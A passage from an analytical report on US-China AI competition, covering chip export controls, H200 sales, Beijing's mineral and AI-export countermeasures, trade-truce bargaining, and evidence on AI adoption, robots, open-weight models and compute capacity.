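The actual figure was 56 billion yuan higher, or about $8 billion. That is modest for such a large industry, and three rounds are too few to establish a trend.

Chipmaking equipment offers better evidence that the controls hastened self-reliance. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market stayed low through 2021, despite seven years of heavy state support, then rose to 35% by 2025, above the official target of 30%. Fear of losing foreign suppliers explains this sudden rise better than state money alone, although some Chinese tools may simply have become good enough at about that time. Chinese chipmakers as a whole still supplied only about 30% of the chips used in the country in 2025, against a target of 70%.

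A before-and-after comparison that starts in October 2022 would understate the effect of American pressure as a whole. Washington had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so Chinese companies by then already had reason to worry about foreign suppliers.

One useful test would compare products the US restricted with similar ones it did not. If the controls caused the shift to Chinese suppliers, those suppliers should have gained faster in the restricted products. CSIS finds the shift easiest to see in older kinds of chips, which the US has mostly left alone. Perhaps Chinese buyers were guarding against future controls, or perhaps Chinese companies would have won this market anyway because they had built so many factories. Records of when and why each factory began testing Chinese tools could help show which explanation is right, but few outsiders can see them.

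Chinese companies' reactions to changes in US policy are another test. They ordered H200s in huge numbers after the US agreed to allow them, which shows that many still preferred Nvidia. Alibaba's response to the November 2026 rule is direct evidence that new controls change companies' plans. It promised to invest more heavily in Chinese computing power. Its new AI capacity after 2027 will come mainly from chips designed by its own T-Head unit, according to Caixin. Wu added that "domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected", Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* reports.

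But plans and money don't guarantee more chips. Before 2022 Chinese chipmakers lacked willing customers, and the controls supplied them. Huawei can now sell every chip it makes, but it is short of memory and good factory capacity. Further restrictions on Nvidia would lengthen the wait for Huawei's chips, which is already more than a year. They would also raise Chinese chipmakers' prices and profits, which would help them expand later but add little to output in the next year or two. Each new ban therefore probably does less to hasten China's self-reliance than the controls did in 2022.

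The controls might be worthwhile even if they hasten China's self-reliance, provided powerful AI comes soon. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues that much depends on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or a decade or more. AI Futures Project thinks China may make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and that strict controls on chips, tools and components could delay this until the late 2030s. It also accepts that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come only in the 2030s.

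### Selling China older chips

The debate over selling the H200 to China is about the same question. Supporters of the sales argue that the chip is a generation old, that selling it keeps Chinese developers on CUDA, and that a ban would only send them to Huawei. Chinese companies did choose Nvidia when they were free to, which gives this argument some support.

But this argument works only if Chinese companies are still free to choose American chips. Beijing has kept out most H200s and told companies to use Chinese chips, so the United States can't keep China dependent on American chips just by allowing their sale.

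The case for keeping China dependent also assumes that each Nvidia chip would replace a Huawei one. With Huawei sold out, most H200s would add to China's computing power instead. Asia Society adds that H200s in Chinese data centres would free some of Huawei's chips for export. This is plausible, since Huawei shelved its worldwide sales because demand at home was so strong. Keeping China dependent would make more sense if Chinese supply caught up with demand, because an H200 might then replace a Huawei chip.

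The most direct objection to the sales is that they strengthen Chinese developers. In March 2026 IFP estimated that the million or so H200s the US rule could allow would have about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. Epoch AI later gave a higher estimate of Huawei's output, which would mean the H200s had only slightly more computing power than Huawei's production alone. By either estimate, the sales would add a large amount of computing power.

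IFP also argues that new H200s would take chips away from American buyers. Nvidia's H200 and its faster B200 use the same kind of memory stack, six in an H200 and eight in a B200. If the supply of stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s uses up the memory for

100,000 × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

Each B200 has the computing power of nearly 2.3 H100s, so China would gain about 100,000 H100-equivalents and other buyers, mostly American, would lose about 170,000.

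This applies to newly made chips, not to those already in Nvidia's warehouses. Sales of the H100 and H200 outside China fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, and Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock. IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted the stocked chips at current prices. It found strong evidence about new production, because TSMC and the memory makers were sold out. After making about 250,000 more H200s for China, Nvidia reportedly paused production in early March to wait for Beijing's approval and gave the factory capacity to its newer Rubin chips.

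China's gain affects the overall gap more than the loss to American buyers does. On the figures for the end of 2025, a million more H200s in China would have narrowed the gap from about 5:1 to 3.8:1. If all of them had been newly made and had displaced B200s for American customers, the gap would have been 3.3:1.

### Beijing's objections and countermeasures

Chinese leaders see the chip controls as part of an effort to hold their country down. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". American officials have usually replied that the controls are narrow and protect national security. But Sullivan's stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible goes well beyond keeping chips out of weapons, so the Chinese charge has some basis.

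After the November 2026 rule, China's commerce ministry said that the US was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries and destabilising the chip supply chain, the state-run Global Times reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026). The first complaint is partly new, because earlier rules mostly governed goods going to Chinese buyers, while this one also governs what a Malaysian company may do with chips it already owns.

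China's most effective response has been to restrict minerals. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, as the two countries raised tariffs on each other, it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, which carmakers and chipmakers need. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the shortages soon threatened factories in the United States and Europe. These restrictions have given China faster leverage in trade disputes, because a factory can run out of rare-earth magnets in weeks, while chip controls take years to have their full effect.

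On 16 October 2026 Beijing also proposed controls on exports of its own AI technology. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. The draft would bar companies from exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or agents designed for defence and critical infrastructure. Exports of some chip designs could face restrictions, as could those of models with at least two trillion parameters, according to the Associated Press story *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026). Several leading Chinese models are above that size.

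The draft has large exceptions. Foreigners could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), and they would offer simpler licences for open-source exports and Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. Companies have had to register some transfers since the day Beijing published the draft.

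The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country. One reason it gave was misuse, including AI that can write and modify malicious software. The draft would be fairly mild retaliation, because American developers don't depend on Chinese models. It would matter more if Beijing used the licences to stop companies from publishing their best models. Earlier in the year, officials had reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Such limits would deprive foreign users of free models and American developers of a chance to study Chinese methods, but they would also weaken Chinese companies' main way of winning users abroad.

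### What trade talks did to the controls

Since 2025 the two governments have bargained over chips, minerals, tariffs and farm goods at the same time.

| Date | Trade dispute | US chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Tariffs rise, and China restricts rare earths | Washington blocks the H20 |
| July 2025 | Talks over rare earths continue | Washington promises licences for the H20 |
| November 2025 | A one-year truce begins | Washington suspends the Affiliates Rule |
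| January 2026 | The truce holds | Washington allows applications to sell the H200 |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi extend the truce to 10 January 2027 | No major change |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Washington restricts remote access |

The evidence is stronger for some of these links than for others. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the rare-earths deal. The link is even clearer for the Affiliates Rule, because China announced much wider rare-earth controls ten days after BIS published the rule, and each side then suspended its measure for a year. The link is more doubtful for the H200 decision, because Nvidia had lobbied hard for it and Beijing showed little interest in the chips.

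At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November 2026, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no change to the chip controls. The remote-access rule took effect the same day. China's official account did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China had agreed to ease its restrictions on rare earths, but shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China has learned to carry out its promises step by step, which leaves it something to withhold if Washington gets tougher.

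The timing makes it hard to argue that the trade talks have stopped Washington from tightening the rules. But the politics of that month were unusual because Huang, one of the strongest advocates of chip sales, had resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, and Nvidia did not reinstate him until 23 November. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, as saying that officials in Beijing blame divisions within the administration for the new rule and see Trump as their best hope of stopping more.

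Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The truce and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule both end on 10 January. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to end in late November. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

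So far the bargaining has affected second-best chips and the reach of the Entity List. Washington has kept its restrictions on Nvidia's best chips and on EUV machines, and these restrictions probably do the most to hold China back. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns that erratic policy makes it hard for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to plan. Their companies give up Chinese sales to support the controls and have less reason to do so if Washington may trade the controls away for minerals or soybeans.

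## Does China lead in putting AI to use?

China leads in factory robots and open-weight models, but there is no good evidence that it uses AI more than the United States overall. Survey results conflict because the surveys used different questions and sampled different people, and official Chinese figures are too vaguely defined to show which country uses AI more. The chip shortage does little to limit simple uses such as chatbots, but it limits AI agents much more because they need far more computing power.

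On 3 November 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission claimed that China led the world in the speed of AI development and the scale of its use, according to People's Daily. If use matters more than invention, China could lead in AI without ever having the best model.

### Lessons from earlier industrial revolutions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the best-known case for judging countries by how widely they use a technology. He argues that a country pulls ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, through many industries. Many people assume instead that the lead goes to the country that invents a technology or dominates the newest industry. Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which he discusses in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), draws on the history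 of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan.

In the late 19th century, for example, Germany dominated the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits America's wide use of machine tools and its many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. Ding thinks it failed largely because American companies used computers in more kinds of work.

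These cases make the theory plausible, but there are only a few of them, and the countries differed in many other ways. AI might also be an exception if a lead in inventing it compounds, as Anthropic expects.

In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. He divided the indicators in a 2020 global ranking of countries into innovation and diffusion (which includes links between universities and businesses). China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with America's 26.9. He also noted that over 85% of US firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. He compared China to the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led analysts to overrate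 its technology as a whole.

Most of this evidence predates ChatGPT and measures a general capacity to spread technology, not the use of AI. Ding also cited his earlier judgement that China was "years, not months" behind in language models, which is no longer true. But the narrower gap makes his main argument more important, because if two countries have nearly equal models, the difference will come from how they use them. He limited the argument to long-run economic growth and accepted that being first may matter more for military power.

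### What surveys find

CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares figures from Microsoft, the consultancy McKinsey and the software company SAS, and finds they contradict each other.

| Source | Sample | What it counts | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS, 2024 | Managers at 1,600 organisations worldwide | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| SAS, 2024 | The same | Organisations that have fully implemented it | 19% | 24% |
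| McKinsey, 2025 | Respondents in Greater China and North America | Use of AI for work | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Working-age population | People using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China's lead in the SAS survey comes entirely from experiments. NBC Connecticut reports that 64% of the Chinese organisations were still running initial trials, compared with 41% of the American ones:

China: 64% + 19% = 83%

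United States: 41% + 24% = 65%

By Microsoft's estimates, Americans are much more likely than Chinese people to use AI, but China still has more users, about 150 million to America's 58 million, because its population is so much larger. Microsoft bases its estimates partly on data from its own software, so it may miss many Chinese people who use AI on their phones.

Estimates for the United States alone vary even more. The Census Bureau's nationally representative survey found that 17% to 20% of businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. By December 2026 the share was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* puts adoption at about 70%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States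 and three other countries.

The two American figures probably differ partly because most businesses are small, and the Census Bureau found that small firms use AI less. The figures are about 50 percentage points apart, while the largest gap between the two countries in the table is 18. A comparison between the countries is therefore worth little unless the same people ask the same question of similar companies in both.

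### Official Chinese figures

The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, reported that more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June 2026. About 76% of them used it to answer questions, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The total is an estimate (王, 2026, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*). It is more than four times Microsoft's figure from the previous year. Use has grown quickly, but the two organisations are probably counting different things.

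The figures for businesses are harder to reconcile. In July 2026 the industry ministry said that over 30% of larger manufacturers used AI (Sina's *制造业AI应用普及率超30%，智能终端加快走向消费市场* (2026)). By December the NDRC said that AI's "overall penetration rate" in key industries had passed 80% (Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026)). Both could be true if, for example, the NDRC counts an industry's leading companies and the ministry counts every manufacturer above a certain size.

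That 80% isn't comparable with the AI Plus target of 70% by 2027, which is for smart devices and agents. The closest official figure is that 38.7% of internet users had bought a smart device online in the previous six months. That counts only recent buyers, so it doesn't show how many people own a device or whether China is on course to meet the target.

Using AI also does not guarantee benefits. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* reports that almost half of the 205 Chinese executives in a Deloitte survey said returns were below expectations, and many could not calculate them. The NBER study found that the effects on productivity in its four countries were still small. Ding's theory is about economic growth, and neither China nor the United States has yet shown enough growth from AI use to test it.

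### What 1,181 AI developers work on

RAND's August 2026 report, *AI Development in the United States and China*, is a database of companies that develop AI. It leaves out companies that only use AI, so it can't show which country has adopted more AI. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, calls the report a survey, but RAND didn't question the companies.

RAND's researchers began with 26,629 possible AI developers, drawn from career records, scientific papers, patents and company lists. They kept 743 American and 438 Chinese companies for which there was public evidence of AI development. They then used a language model to search for details of each company, and people checked its answers for 25 companies. The researchers dropped the categories in which the model and the people often disagreed.

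The numbers of companies below come from multiplying RAND's percentages by its totals. The row on humanoid robots uses figures from Huxiu's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026).

| Field | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 30% (about 130) | 15% (about 110) |
| Transport | 26% (about 115) | 15% (about 110) |
| Energy | 12% (about 55) | 6% (about 45) |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 17% (about 75) | 28% (about 210) |
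| Humanoid robots | 12% (about 55) | 2% (about 15) |

Chinese developers concentrate much more on physical industries than American ones do. But the United States has nearly as many developers in manufacturing and transport, because it has more developers overall. China's clearest lead is in humanoid robots. The true Chinese numbers may be higher, since Chinese companies publish less about themselves. The database also counts a huge carmaker and a small start-up as one company each.

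### Robots

China had just over five times as many factory robots in operation as the United States in 2024, with 2,027,200 compared to 393,700, according to CSIS. China also has about four times as many people, so it had roughly 25% more robots per person.

Most of these machines have little to do with recent progress in AI. *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, describes most of them as fixed machines that each do one job, such as sorting or assembly. Foreign companies also make many of them. Japanese and European firms have about 85% of the market for traditional industrial robots, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, though China is more competitive in cheaper, more flexible robots that rely more on software.

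Humanoid robots depend more on AI than industrial robots do. China built 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90% of the world total, compared with 556,000 industrial robots. China's industry ministry expects humanoid output to pass 100,000 in 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China tech war expands to humanoid robots* (2026). That would be about eight times the 2025 total, but output is a poor measure of useful work because many of the earlier robots went to training centres and research labs. MERICS reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are still only about half as efficient as people.

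The United States limited imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots earlier in 2026, and China has announced export controls on heavy-duty robots and the software used to develop them. The research firm IDC estimates that the American limits could cut US revenue from humanoids by 58% (Ganglani, 2026, *Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%*). China is also vulnerable because its humanoid makers depend on Nvidia's chips and software.

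### Chinese models abroad

Many foreign programmers have adopted Chinese open-weight models. OpenRouter is a service that gives developers access to about 300 models. RAND found that at the end of 2024, American models handled 85% to 90% of the tokens that went through the service's leading models, while Chinese models handled almost none. By April 2026 the two countries' shares were about equal, Huxiu reports.

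OpenRouter attracts developers who care about price and are willing to switch, so it overstates China's share of the whole market. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) measured visits to AI websites in 135 countries between April 2024 and May 2025 and found that the Chinese share rose from about 3% to 13%. They doubt that price explains much of ordinary users' choices, since these users mostly use free versions.

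Price matters much more to businesses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although they had the same score on one general index. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track. The committee sees a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and compares it to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment.

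The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without the developer's help, and can often switch to another model more easily than a telecoms company can replace its network. Dependence is a bigger risk if users rely on a steady supply of new Chinese models or rent access from the developers.

### Why developers give models away, and why they may stop

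Releasing models openly suits a company that is short of chips. Customers who download a model supply the computing power to run it, so the company can reach far more users than its own chips could serve. Outsiders also adapt the model and find faults in it. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen.

Luong thinks this helps China in two ways. Wide use of open models leads to improvements that attract more users, and cheap models in factories and robots produce specialised data for training better ones. She argues that US chip controls mainly affect the first and could leave the second untouched. The argument about factory data is plausible for robots, which have no equivalent of the internet's supply of text to train on. But a developer doesn't automatically receive data from companies that run its model themselves, and data from one production line may be of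 little use on another.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop making its most powerful models freely downloadable. This would make commercial sense, because once a model is public, other cloud companies can sell access to it without having paid to train it. The House committee thinks Chinese developers have already begun trying to make more money from their users. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for 12 days before it published the weights, and it could easily make that delay longer.

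Beijing also has reasons to restrict the release of models, and its draft export controls could let it do so. Criminals in China, like those anywhere else, could use a model that can find and exploit software flaws. But the chip shortage gives developers a reason to keep releasing weights, because a developer that closes its model has to serve every customer from its own or rented chips.

### Does use escape the chip shortage?

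Answering questions takes surprisingly little of China's computing power. Suppose that 700 million people each use 5,000 tokens a day on a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, they need

700 million × 5,000 × 2 × 37 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ operations a day

China's official AI computing capacity was 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, according to 郑 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布*. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. If the chips reach 5% of their rated speed while serving users, which is a cautious guess, they can do

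2,185 × 10¹⁸ × 86,400 seconds × 0.05 ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations a day

The chatbots would then take about 3% of the country's capacity. But if 100 million office workers had agents that each processed a million new tokens a day, the agents would take nearly 80%, leaving little for training or making video. These shares depend on rough assumptions, but under any of them the agents would need almost 30 times as much computing power as the chatbots. A country could therefore have AI on every phone and still lack the computing power to use agents as widely as the United States.

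Officially reported capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, which implies about 790 exaflops a year earlier. The government's figure for the end of 2025 was 1,590. If all three figures measure the same thing, capacity doubled in the second half of 2025 but grew by only 37% in the first half of 2026. That slowdown is consistent with a chip shortage, though six months is too short a period to prove it.

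DeepSeek and Z.ai have both had to turn customers away, which is the strongest evidence that the chip shortage affects services. But Tencent says it needs few chips to run its models, and DeepSeek permanently cut its prices in 2026, which a company that couldn't serve its existing customers would be unlikely to do. The shortage therefore seems to affect some companies and products much more than others, and coding agents are among the most exposed.
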